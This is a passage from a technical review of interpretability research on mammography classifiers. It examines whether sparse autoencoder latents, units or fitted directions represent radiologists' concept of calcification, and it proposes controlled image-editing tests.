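The ranking uses a latent's average activation within a class, not the difference between the classes, which puts calcification latents at a disadvantage. The last layer has about 48 by 29 positions per mammogram, or 1,392. To illustrate with invented activations, suppose a calcification latent has an activation of 10 at five positions on every calcified image and zero elsewhere. Its average on calcified images is 50/1,392, or 0.036. A background latent with an activation of 0.5 at 700 positions on every image has an average of 0.25 in both classes. It ranks well above the calcification latent even though it can't distinguish the classes. Ranking by the difference between the two class averages would give 0 for the background latent and 0.036 for the calcification latent.

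Latent 13867 ranked first on Nakka's list for images with suspicious calcifications after fine-tuning, and its average activation clearly differed between the two classes. Latent 15699, also near the top, responded to the background and stayed active in both classes, before and after fine-tuning. Nakka takes this as evidence that the model partly relies on features unrelated to the finding.

High activity is weak evidence of reliance, however, and the structure of the classifier explains why.

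### Interventions just before a linear classifier

Only a linear classifier comes after the layer that Nakka studied. Assuming that the network first averages each feature map, as networks of this design normally do, the score with reconstructed activations is

score = b + Σ (w · dⱼ) · z̄ⱼ

Here w is the vector of the classifier's weights for the 2,048 units, dⱼ is the direction of latent j, z̄ⱼ is that latent's average activation on the image, and b combines the constants. As with a unit in the last layer of a ResNet, setting a latent to zero removes one term from this sum, so anyone with the weights could calculate the effect without running the intervention.

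The same sum can be written in terms of units. In an invented example with two units, the classifier's weights are 1 and 2, a latent's direction is (0.6, 0.8), and its average activation is 0.5. The latent adds (0.6 + 1.6) × 0.5 = 1.1 to the score. In terms of units, it raises the first by 0.3 and the second by 0.4, which after weighting add 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. Because latents and units both divide up the same score, the test can be run on either.

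Such an intervention can establish which terms make up the score, but a term affects the AUC only if it varies between images. If latent 15699 had the same average activation on every mammogram, removing it would change every score by the same amount and leave the AUC unchanged. If its average varied for reasons unrelated to calcifications, such as how much of the image lies outside the breast, it would act as noise, and removing it could raise the AUC. The classifier would gain from it only if its average varied with the calcification labels. Removing latent 15699 alone would distinguish these cases, but Nakka reports results only for groups of latents.

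The AUC also stays the same when every image's score shifts by the same amount. Keeping ten latents might, for example, lower every score by 4 (an invented figure) and turn every positive classification negative. Recovering the AUC therefore shows that the retained latents rank the images correctly, but not that they reproduce the classifier's decisions.

A more serious gap is the lack of a control that removes random latents. Nakka removed the latents with the largest average activations, and removing large activations could worsen the score whatever they represent. Choosing the control latents uniformly at random would not rule this out. If 500 of the 16,384 latents were active on typical images (another invented figure), ten random latents would include an active one less than a third of the time, so removing them would usually do nothing. A fair control would use latents from outside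 the top ten with average activations similar to those removed.

The result for keeping latents needs a control too. Fine-tuning on calcification labels trains the last layer to separate the two classes, so many of its units may vary with the label. Ten strongly active units, or ten latents from lower down the list, might also recover most of the AUC. Nakka's experiment shows that a small set of latents is nearly sufficient, but not whether other sets of the same size would work as well.

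### Where the latents are active

Nakka also tested whether the latents respond in the right place. For each of the ten top-ranked latents for images with the finding, he kept the positions above the 95th percentile of its heat map, drew boxes around them and compared these with the radiologists' boxes. A predicted box counted as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with a radiologist's box was above 0.25. The score, mean average precision, summarises what share of predicted boxes are correct as the method finds more of the marked findings, and a perfect score is 1. The means in the last column are calculated from the ten published values.

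| Finding and model | Top-ranked latent | Range over ten latents | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcification, fine-tuned | 0.256 | 0.005–0.278 | 0.107 |
| Calcification, pretrained | 0.057 | 0.002–0.085 | 0.033 |
| Mass, fine-tuned | 0.295 | 0–0.316 | 0.168 |
| Mass, pretrained | 0.045 | 0.018–0.053 | 0.028 |

These figures conflict with the accompanying text. The first four mass latents score 0.295, 0.316, 0.308 and 0.286, all higher than the best calcification latent, and seven mass latents score above 0.1, compared with four calcification latents. Yet Nakka reports from example heat maps that seven of the ten calcification latents respond strongly inside the marked region, whereas the mass latents align only weakly. The table covers all the marked images, so it deserves more weight than the examples.

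The top-ranked latent, 13867, has a score of 0.256. Latent 15699, which appears to be second on the list, scores 0.007, as one would expect of a background latent. The next two score 0.005 and 0.007. These low scores show that a high average activation is a poor predictor of whether a latent finds calcifications. The tenth latent has the highest score of those Nakka examined, 0.278, but latents further down the list may score higher.

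The method may account for some of the low scores. Five percent of a 1,520-by-912 image is about 69,000 pixels. If a latent's strongest 5% of positions form one block, a radiologist's box inside it must cover at least a quarter of that area to reach an IoU of 0.25. A cluster whose box is smaller than about 132 by 132 pixels would then count as missed even if the latent responded in the right place. Masses are usually larger, so this affects them less.

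Other methods also locate calcifications less well than masses. Ghosh, Poynton and colleagues used the radiologists' boxes to train a standard object detector on top of the frozen Mammo-CLIP encoder. At a stricter IoU threshold of 0.5, it scored 0.17 for calcifications and 0.39 for masses.

Fine-tuning raised the mean scores about threefold for calcifications and sixfold for masses, but the second, third and fourth calcification latents score lower in the fine-tuned model than in the pretrained one. Nakka takes the low pretrained scores as a sign that the pretrained model often relies on irrelevant background. The scores may instead be low because the autoencoder was trained only on the fine-tuned calcification classifier and so decomposes the pretrained model's activations less well. Training a separate autoencoder on each model would test this.

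### Combining the original units

*Mammo-CLIP* also presents Mammo-FActOR, a method that uses the original units to locate findings. It takes a report sentence that mentions a finding and learns how strongly each unit's feature map matches the sentence by contrasting images with and without the finding. It then multiplies each feature map by its learned weight and adds the results to produce a heat map for the finding, without using any of the radiologists' boxes.

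Ghosh and colleagues scored these heat maps with the same 95th-percentile rule and an IoU of 0.25. The best version reached 0.25 for calcifications and 0.45 for masses. The best of Nakka's ten latents in the fine-tuned models reached 0.278 for calcifications and 0.316 for masses. A weighted combination of units therefore scored close to the best single latent for calcifications and clearly higher for masses.

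The comparison is loose because the encoders differ. Mammo-FActOR used the frozen encoder, where none of the autoencoder's top ten latents scored above 0.085 for calcifications or 0.053 for masses. But Mammo-FActOR had the advantage of report sentences that mention the finding, while the autoencoder learned without labels. The comparison also leaves out single units. Ghosh, Poynton and colleagues display the three highest-weighted feature maps for each finding but give no localisation scores for them.

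### Latents that raise the predicted cancer risk

Nakka's main classifier predicted calcification, so it had to use something related to the calcification labels. It is harder to tell whether a model uses calcifications when it predicts something else, as the 2018 cancer classifiers did. In *Mammo-FM*, Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues (2025) built tools that could be used to test this for cancer risk prediction. Their model has the same type of image encoder as Mammo-CLIP but was trained on 821,326 mammograms of 140,677 patients at four American institutions.

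The encoder was not trained on VinDr-Mammo, but a linear probe on the frozen encoder, fitted with VinDr-Mammo labels, reached an AUC of 0.94 for calcifications. This compares with 0.88 for a version trained only on the Pittsburgh data and 0.74 for MedSigLIP, a general medical image encoder. MedSigLIP takes images of only 448 by 448 pixels, which could erase small deposits, but the two encoders also differ in their training.

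For interpretation, the team trained a Matryoshka autoencoder with 16,384 latents on about 1.2 million positions from Boston mammograms. With its reconstructions, the AUC for calcifications stayed at 0.95, while the AUC for masses fell from 0.79 to 0.77. The latents together therefore retain the information a classifier needs to detect calcifications, though no single latent necessarily represents them.

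The training sample may contain too few calcifications for the autoencoder to learn a latent for them. At 1,392 positions per image, its 1.2 million positions correspond to about 860 whole mammograms. If 5% of these showed a cluster covering four positions (invented rates), only about 170 training examples would contain calcifications. Using a latent for them would do little to reduce the average error that the autoencoder is trained to minimise.

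Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among contributors, to find out which latents affect the predicted risk. They switched the latents on one at a time in random order and measured how much each one changed the predicted risk. They then averaged each latent's changes over 100 random orders to estimate its Shapley value, because calculating all possible combinations of 16,384 latents is not feasible.

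This handles redundancy better than removing one latent at a time. Suppose the predicted risk is 0.7 if either of two calcification latents is active and 0.1 if neither is. Removing one of them from the complete set changes nothing. In a random order, whichever comes first raises the risk by 0.6 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.3. (The risks are invented.)

The intervention also passes through more of the network than Nakka's. The risk model combines four views of the breasts in a small transformer, which can weigh the views against each other, so a latent's effect can depend on the rest of the input. But with random orders, the model often receives activations that lack a large share of the latents. It was not trained on such inputs, so its response to them may be a poor guide to how it processes real mammograms. The risk model was also trained to imitate the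 predictions of an earlier model, MIRAI, so the Shapley values describe the imitation rather than MIRAI itself.

### Naming a latent by ablation

After ranking the latents, Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues linked each important one to a sentence in the patient's report. They calculated the similarity between the reconstructed image and every sentence, set the latent to zero, and recalculated it. They used the sentence whose similarity fell most as the latent's description.

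In the paper's example, the most influential latent for a high-risk patient was active on a mass in the left breast, and its sentence was "Mass in the left breast needs additional imaging". The location and the text agree, which is better evidence than either alone.

Still, some sentence always shows the largest fall in similarity, so every latent gets a description. The Boston reports average 32 words, and in a report with three sentences, a random choice would pick the right one a third of the time. Similarity also measures how well the image and text match, which is a different output from the predicted risk. For example, a latent that responds to a mass and the dense tissue around it may match the sentence because of the mass but raise the risk because of the density.

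For calcifications, Ghosh and colleagues report how well the full set of latents preserves the information, but give no AUC or localisation score for individual latents. They say that latents specialise in patterns including calcifications, but they don't measure how many specialise in calcifications or how much those latents raise the predicted risk. Summing the Shapley values of the calcification latents separately for patients with and without calcified lesions would show whether the risk model uses these latents.

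### One gradient direction

Bertrand and Cardei (2026), in *Gradient-Based Latent Decomposition Reveals Mechanisms of Feature Degradation in Weakly Supervised Mammography*, seem to offer evidence against a single calcification direction. They cropped 3,550 lesions from a curated version of the DDSM films and trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. The code has only 256 numbers, whereas a sparse autoencoder has a long list of latents. Two small classifiers take the code as input, one to separate masses from calcifications and the other to separate benign from malignant lesions.

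For each image, they calculated the gradient of the lesion-type score, which is the direction in which a small change to the code alters that score fastest. They then split the code z into a part along this direction and a remainder:

z₁ = (z · g)g and z_res = z − z₁

where g is the gradient scaled to length 1. They measured the AUC for masses against calcifications with the full code and with each part alone.

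| Input to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full code | 0.866 |
| Part along the gradient | 0.611 |
| Remainder | 0.801 |
| Random directions, average | 0.525 |

The gradient direction did not differ significantly from random directions (p = 0.16). Bertrand and Cardei conclude that a single direction lacks the capacity for the task and that most of the information lies outside it.

The experiment does not support such a general claim because it did not include a search for the best direction. It measured each image along the classifier's gradient. Because the classifier has two layers, this gradient can point in different directions for different lesions, whereas a concept direction has to be the same for all images.

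A linear classifier's gradient equals its weights w everywhere. The part of the code along w gives the same score as the full code, and the remainder gives every image the same score, for an AUC of 0.5. A split into 0.611 and 0.801 can therefore arise only because the classifier is not linear. The split reflects how this classifier responds when part of its usual input is missing. A new classifier trained on one fitted direction could do much better.

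Bertrand and Cardei also point out that only about 4.4% of the code's length lies along the gradient, but a component's share of the length does not measure how much information it holds. Hypothetically, if every code had a length of 100 and its component along some direction were 4 for calcifications and −4 for masses, that component would separate the lesions perfectly despite being only 4% of the length.

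A direct test would be to fit one direction v to the training images, score each test image by v · z, and calculate the AUC. The linear probes on Mammo-CLIP and Mammo-FM were essentially this test, and they found good directions. But they used different networks and had a different task, which was to detect whether a whole mammogram contained calcifications.

Bertrand and Cardei also compared the classifiers' predictions on original and rebuilt images. Agreement was five percentage points lower for the benign-or-malignant classifier than for the lesion-type classifier. This matters for the autoencoder studies because an autoencoder could likewise preserve the presence of calcifications but lose the details of shape on which a diagnosis depends. However, the benign-or-malignant classifier had an AUC of only 0.552, so many of its predictions may have been close to guesses and easily reversed.

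### Units and latents on the same task

These results suggest that the last layer holds calcification information in directions rather than in single units. Fitted directions perform well in two encoders, and a weighted sum of feature maps locates calcifications about as well as the best latent that Nakka examined. The evidence is limited because the studies that used directions did not compare them with single units. A linear probe can also put most of its weight on one unit, and none of these studies reports how the weights are distributed.

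None of these studies compares the original units with latents on the same calcification task. Salahuddin and colleagues labelled units of a Mammo-CLIP encoder but report no ablation of unit 242, and Nakka reports no results for single units. The fine-tuned calcification classifier would allow a direct comparison, since its score is a sum over either units or latents. A researcher could rank the units, and separately the latents, by how much their contributions to the score differ between calcified and other training images. The researcher could then keep only the top one, five or ten of each and compare the AUC on test images, which would show whether the information is more concentrated in latents. The localisation test could be run on the same ranked lists.

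The ranking and the final scores must come from different images, because 16,384 latents offer eight times as many chances of a lucky match as 2,048 units. The test would also need random directions and equally active latents as controls. If one unit matched the best latent, the autoencoder would have added little for calcifications. If it took several hundred units to match ten latents, this would be strong evidence that the network spreads calcification information over many units.

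## Is it the radiologist's concept of calcification?

A direction fitted to the network's activations can separate mammograms with and without calcifications even if the network only detects small bright specks, because in most images those specks are calcium deposits. The radiologist's concept excludes noise and distinguishes deposits by shape and arrangement. To decide whether a unit represents this concept, we first need a standard for what counts as representing a concept.

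### Freiesleben's two conditions

Timo Freiesleben proposes such a standard in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, the 2023 paper that found the ablation evidence for concept units unconvincing. He leaves open what concepts are and describes what they do. A concept applies to some things and not to others, and having it enables a person to perform certain tasks. A child has learned addition, for example, if she can solve sums she has never seen before. A part of a model represents a learned concept if it meets two conditions:

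- Coactivation: the part is active when the model receives instances of the concept.
- Functional role: removing or changing the part takes away or changes the role that the concept plays in the prediction.

Freiesleben concludes that networks may well learn human concepts but probably don't represent them in single units. Some of his evidence is weaker than he suggests. He objects that even the best example units in Network Dissection overlap with their concepts by at most 30%, but the method's threshold often rules out much higher scores. His other objection is harder to answer, because a unit's activating alongside a concept doesn't by itself show that the network uses the unit for anything. He says he would accept the single-unit view if shown a network whose units activate with human concepts and whose predictions no longer reflect those concepts when the units are removed.

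No published calcification unit has passed that test. The experts' descriptions from 2018 and the phrases for unit 242 cover only coactivation. Nakka removed latents in groups, without equally active controls. The definition also allows combinations of model parts, so a direction could meet both conditions even if no single unit does.

These conditions are not strict enough for calcifications, however. Suppose a unit responds to any bright speck, and the only specks in the test images are calcifications. The unit activates on all the calcified patches, and removing it lowers the share of calcified cancers detected from 90% to 40% (invented figures). It meets both conditions, yet it would respond just as strongly to film noise. Conversely, a genuine calcification unit can fail the second condition if another unit duplicates it.

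Freiesleben calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. "Bright speck" meets that definition too, so a unit can represent a human concept without representing the radiologist's. He also describes the philosopher Boge's view that networks develop proxies, which can stand in for a concept in certain contexts but lack its meaning and its relations to other concepts. A speck unit would be a good proxy for calcification on clean images but a poor one on noisy films.

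Distinguishing a proxy from the concept requires images on which the two lead to different answers. One approach is to remove a known kind of information from mammograms and test whether the performance of radiologists and networks declines in the same way.

### Four ways to damage a mammogram

Oleszkiewicz, Makino and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the robustness of deep neural network classifiers for breast cancer screening*, tested two classifiers trained on a New York University collection of 229,426 screening examinations. The Deep Multi-View classifier (DMV) takes all four standard images of an examination together. The Globally-Aware Multiple Instance Classifier (GMIC) scans one image with a small network, selects suspicious patches and examines them with a larger network.

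The team blurred the test images, kept only their fine detail, added random noise, or cut them into 64 squares and shuffled the squares. The table gives the AUC in each case.

| Classifier | Unchanged | Blurred | Fine detail only | Noise | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMV | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| GMIC | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Blurring reduced performance the least. For GMIC, the AUC fell to about 0.77 with noise that altered the pixels by the same overall amount as the blur. Performance still fell when the team also blurred the training images, so the unfamiliarity of blurred images cannot explain the whole loss, and some of the fine detail must have helped with diagnosis.

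Oleszkiewicz and colleagues argued that a mammogram classifier should be sensitive to blur, because blur hides microcalcifications. Researchers usually regard such sensitivity as a fault in classifiers of everyday photographs, since people can still recognise the blurred objects. But the study's only evidence that blur lowered performance by hiding microcalcifications was a few example patches. Its AUC combined all types of lesion, and it included no radiologists.

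### Ten radiologists and nine levels of blur

*Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2020) added both. The team gave ten radiologists the same 720 examinations (1,440 breasts) from the New York collection. Biopsies had found cancer in 62 breasts and benign lesions in 356, and the other 1,022 had no biopsy. Of the malignant breasts, 26 had microcalcifications. The team grouped masses, asymmetries and architectural distortions together as soft-tissue lesions because only 30 malignant cases were available.

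The blur works on spatial frequencies, the number of light-dark cycles per millimetre of breast. Fine detail has high frequencies. For each frequency D, the filter keeps the share

exp(−D² / (2D₀²))

where D₀ sets the strength of the blur. At D = D₀, about 61% remains. The team expressed strength as the wavelength 1/D₀ and used eight levels from 0.17 to 4 mm, plus the sharp original. For a uniformly bright disc, the formula gives the share of the contrast at its centre that survives:

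| Blur | Calcification of 0.1 mm | Calcification of 0.3 mm | Mass of 10 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 mm | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.33 mm | 36% | 98% | 100% |
| 4 mm | 0.3% | 3% | 100% |

Mild blur therefore removes the smallest deposits and softens the outlines of the others. The strongest blur removes almost all microcalcifications but leaves the bright interior of a mass.

Each radiologist judged whether each breast contained a malignant lesion. They saw each examination only once, at a random level of blur, because seeing the same case twice could have influenced the second answer. The team trained five networks of each design and ran them on every examination at every level of blur.

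Because each radiologist had judged only a ninth of the combinations, the team used a statistical model to fill in the rest:

P(malignant) = σ(b + μ + γ + ν)

Here b depends on the type of lesion, μ on the individual case and ν on the reader's habits with that type of lesion. The term γ is the effect of the blur, estimated separately for each level of blur and type of lesion. If the other terms add up to 0, the probability is 0.5 on a sharp image, and a γ of −1 lowers it to 0.27 (invented values). The probability measures confidence, whether or not the answer is right.

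The team measured correctness by comparing the predictions for malignant and other breasts with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 70% of malignant breasts and 20% of the others score above some threshold (these figures are again invented), the gap at that threshold is 0.5.

| Lesions | Radiologists | Networks trained on sharp images | Networks trained on blurred images |
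|---|---|---|---|
| Microcalcifications | Confidence and separation fell | Both fell | Both still fell, slightly less |
| Soft-tissue lesions | Almost no effect | Both fell | Confidence fell less, separation held up |

Makino and colleagues plot the sizes of these effects as curves but do not list the values in the text. The main results, for GMIC, also held for DMV. When the team pooled the two types of lesion, radiologists and networks seemed about equally sensitive to blur, another instance of Simpson's paradox.

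### A conclusion withdrawn

For microcalcifications, mild blur steadily reduced the radiologists' ability to separate malignant from other breasts but did not affect the networks' ability. With the strongest blurs, the radiologists got no worse, while the networks continued to decline. In 2020 the team inferred that networks use different fine detail from radiologists to detect microcalcifications.

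Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) withdrew this inference when they published the study in *Scientific Reports* under the same title. They described the differences as nuanced. Radiologists and networks were both sensitive to blur, so the researchers could not conclude that the two groups use different features for microcalcifications.

The later conclusion is better supported. Both groups could be looking for the same deposits but need different amounts of contrast to find them. Once a radiologist can no longer see any deposits, further blurring removes nothing more that they could see, but a network may still detect a faint trace. The sample is also too small to say much about the exact shape of a curve, since ten radiologists reading 26 malignant breasts at nine levels gives only about 29 readings per level.

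The original inference could still be right. Radiologists may rely on the outlines of deposits, which mild blur softens, while networks may rely only on the presence of specks, which remains detectable. The experiment cannot distinguish this from a difference in sensitivity, because blur weakens both outlines and specks.

For soft-tissue lesions, Makino and colleagues kept the claim that radiologists and networks use different features, but the networks' features may still be medically relevant. The 2020 version called the fine detail that the networks use spurious, yet suggested that it came from the borders of lesions. Radiologists also judge masses by their borders, so a network that relied on borders would be giving too much weight to a recognised sign.

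### Blurring inside and outside the suspicious regions

In a second experiment, seven radiologists read 120 sharp examinations. When they judged a breast malignant, they drew up to three boxes per view, each about 250 by 250 pixels, around the most suspicious regions. The team then blurred only the inside of the boxes, only the outside, or the whole image, and ran the networks trained on sharp images on these blurred versions.

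Mildly blurring only the regions that radiologists had marked affected the microcalcification results about as much as mildly blurring the whole image, so the networks were relying mainly on those regions. With stronger blur, the effect of blurring inside the regions levelled off, but blurring outside them continued to reduce the separation between malignant and other breasts. Both versions of the study conclude that the networks also use fine detail outside the marked regions.

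That detail could still be calcifications. Three boxes of fixed size may not cover deposits scattered over a large part of the breast, and radiologists were asked to mark only the most suspicious regions. Strong blur outside a sharp box also creates an image unlike any in training, which might disturb the network regardless of where the useful information is. The radiologists did not read these partly blurred images, so the experiment does not show how much they use the area outside the boxes.

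Both blurring studies measured the output of whole networks. Researchers could apply the method to a calcification unit by recording its activation at each level of blur, inside and outside the deposits.

### Disagreements in 2026

Two recent studies compare radiologists and AI models on calcifications without changing the images. *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* (Lewis, Wells and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 readers and a version of GMIC adapted to Australian mammograms on the same 30 cases, ten of them cancers. The model detected 80% of the cancers, and the readers detected 63% on average. The model correctly cleared 75% of the other cases, compared with 68% for the readers. The team chose the model's threshold on these same cases, which favours the model.

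The model did badly on seven cases, and most readers were wrong on six. Only one case, a cancer, was in both groups. We would expect about 1.3 shared cases by chance, so the overlap is no evidence that the same cases are hard for both, though the sample is too small to rule this out. Across all cases, the model's scores correlated only weakly (0.37) with the share of readers who identified the case as cancer.

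Radiologists and the model can also make different errors after detecting the same lesion. In one cancer that 63% of readers identified, the model's heat map overlapped the lesion in one view, but the model gave a cancer score of only 0.087. It apparently detected the deposits but classified them as harmless.

Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, studied the opposite disagreement, where AI gave high scores to examinations that radiologists had judged negative. From 130,031 Norwegian screening examinations, they took 120 that two AI models had both ranked in their riskiest 5%. Both radiologists had scored these examinations negative, and no cancer appeared in up to six years. The study compared them with 120 high-scoring examinations in which screening had found cancer. Two radiologists reviewed what the models had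 marked.

| Finding | Without cancer, model A | Without cancer, model B | With cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcifications alone | 72% | 68% | 25% |
| Of those with calcifications: amorphous | 76% | 77% | 25% |
| Of those with calcifications: fine pleomorphic | 1% | 1% | 37.5% |
| Of those with calcifications: scattered diffusely | 26% | 25% | 0% |

Both models gave high scores to diffusely scattered deposits, a pattern that radiologists usually consider benign. The amorphous deposits are less clear evidence that the models' concept differs from the radiologist's, since BI-RADS lists that shape as suspicious and marking it is at least partly consistent with that vocabulary.

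Radiologists also judge whether deposits have changed. The reviewers gave the lowest score to 93% of the cancer-free examinations they could compare with earlier mammograms, and to 58% of the half they reviewed without earlier images. A network that processes one examination at a time cannot make this comparison. The reviewers knew that none of these women had cancer, which probably made them more lenient. Martiniussen and colleagues selected only examinations on which the models and the original radiologists disagreed, so the percentages do not show how often models and radiologists disagree overall.

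### Four rival explanations and how to test them

Researchers can test what a single unit responds to by editing images so that calcifications no longer appear together with the other features it might be detecting. This is more direct than studying disagreements over a diagnosis, which cannot show what any one unit detects.

| The unit may respond to | Change to the image | Result if this explanation is right |
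|---|---|---|
| Bright specks of any kind | Add specks of noise or dust that match real deposits in size and brightness | The added specks activate it as strongly as deposits do |
| Local contrast | Keep the deposits as they are and brighten the tissue around them | Its activation falls with the difference in brightness |
| Scanner or film artefacts | Add film grain or a skin marker to a patch without calcifications, and remove it from one with them | Its activation follows the artefact |
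| Tissue that accompanies calcifications | Erase the deposits and fill the gaps, then paste them into other tissue | It stays active without the deposits and ignores them elsewhere |

The speck explanation is plausible because, according to *Generative AI-Enhanced Microcalcification Detection in Full-Field Digital Mammography* (2025), conventional filters for small bright spots also respond in tissue without calcifications. Researchers therefore use these filters only in regions already chosen by a radiologist or known to contain deposits. Blurring cannot test the speck explanation because it removes both noise specks and deposits.

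Contrast is harder to separate from calcification. *Bayesian Classifier with Simplified Learning Phase for Detecting Microcalcifications in Digital Mammograms* (2010) notes that the brightness and contrast of microcalcifications depend on the surrounding tissue, and that contrast is mostly low in dense breasts. For a pixel of brightness 60 on a background of 10, the invented filter from the start of this report, with 8 at its centre and −1 around it, gives 480 − 80 − 50 = 350. On a background of 50, the same pixel gives 480 − 400 − 50 = 30. People also need contrast to see a deposit, so a unit can respond somewhat less at low contrast and still be called a calcification detector. A unit that also responded to dark specks or to the sharp edge of an implant would be a contrast detector.

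There is evidence that mammogram classifiers respond differently when artefacts are present. Schueppert, Glocker and Roschewitz (2024), in *Radio-opaque artefacts in digital mammography*, labelled 22,012 images from the EMBED collection by hand and trained a detector to find artefacts in all 398,458. They also tested a classifier that separates normal mammograms from those with any finding. Its AUC was 0.86 overall, 0.79 on images with triangular skin markers and 0.72 on images with breast implants. Circular markers, which indicate moles, made no difference.

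Radiologists place triangular markers over lumps that can be felt. By the detector's count, about two-thirds of the images with a triangle had a finding, compared with a quarter of all images. A network can therefore lower its training error by treating the triangle as a sign of disease, and the classifier did label images with triangles as positive almost regardless of the correct answer. But the study did not erase the markers, so the lump itself or the way the image was taken may explain part of the effect. Pasting a triangle onto a normal mammogram would show whether the marker alone changes the classifier's output, and recording the unit's activation on that image would show whether the unit responds to the marker.

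To test for accompanying tissue, researchers can combine deposits and surroundings in all four ways. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on deposits beside a mass, 9 on the deposits alone, 1 on the mass alone and 0 on neither. The deposits account for nearly all of its response. If the two middle values were reversed, the mass would. (These activations are invented.)

All such edits can leave traces that a network detects. As a control, researchers should make the same kind of edit where it changes nothing of interest, for example by erasing and refilling a piece of ordinary tissue. A radiologist should also check that the altered images look realistic.

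A unit that passes all four tests responds to calcium deposits, but it may still ignore the distinctions radiologists draw among them. To test whether it does, one could arrange a dozen real deposits first in two parallel lines along an artery, then in a branching line along a duct, keeping their number, size and brightness the same. A unit named "benign vascular calcifications" should respond much more to the first arrangement. A general calcification unit should respond to both, and the difference between them should appear in other units and in the cancer score. Freiesleben's second condition would then imply that removing the general unit should weaken the network's response to both arrangements but leave its response to masses unchanged.

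### Signs that medicine has not named

A mismatch with the radiologist's vocabulary could also mean that the network has found something useful. In *DeepMiner*, Wu and colleagues hoped that their method "possibly discovers new visual knowledge relevant to medical diagnosis". They chose breast cancer because doctors already know its signs well, so the units could be checked against known features. They expected the method to be more useful for diseases that are less well understood. The 2020 version of the blurring study also suggested that the unfamiliar detail the networks used, if it was not spurious, might contain new biomarkers, or measurable signs of disease.

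The units that matched BI-RADS support the method but not the claim of discovery. In the survey, experts reported whether they saw "recognizable phenomena", so a new sign would most likely be among the 15 of 60 units that neither expert could name. Those 15 would also include artefact detectors and units that mix several patterns.

Such a unit would count as a discovery only if it predicted cancer at hospitals and on scanners not used in training, and added information to what radiologists already record. For example, among women with the same BI-RADS category, breast density and age, cancer might be found in 4% of those whose mammograms activate the unit and 2% of the others (invented rates). Without that comparison, the unit could just be detecting dense tissue.

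The next step would be to test whether radiologists can learn the sign. They could study examples, agree on a description and look for the pattern in new mammograms without knowing the diagnoses. If they agreed with each other and their answers predicted cancer, the sign would have become a human concept in Freiesleben's sense. If they failed, the unit might still be a valid predictor, but nobody could yet say what it detects. Tissue samples from the marked regions could then show whether the pattern has a physical cause. For Makino and colleagues, such a cause distinguishes radiologists' features from mere correlations.

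The study cannot show whether the calcifications that the Norwegian models marked in women without cancer are an early warning sign, because it included these women only if they remained free of cancer. To find out, researchers would have to follow every woman whose calcifications received a high score and compare her later risk of cancer with that of women who had similar calcifications but low scores.
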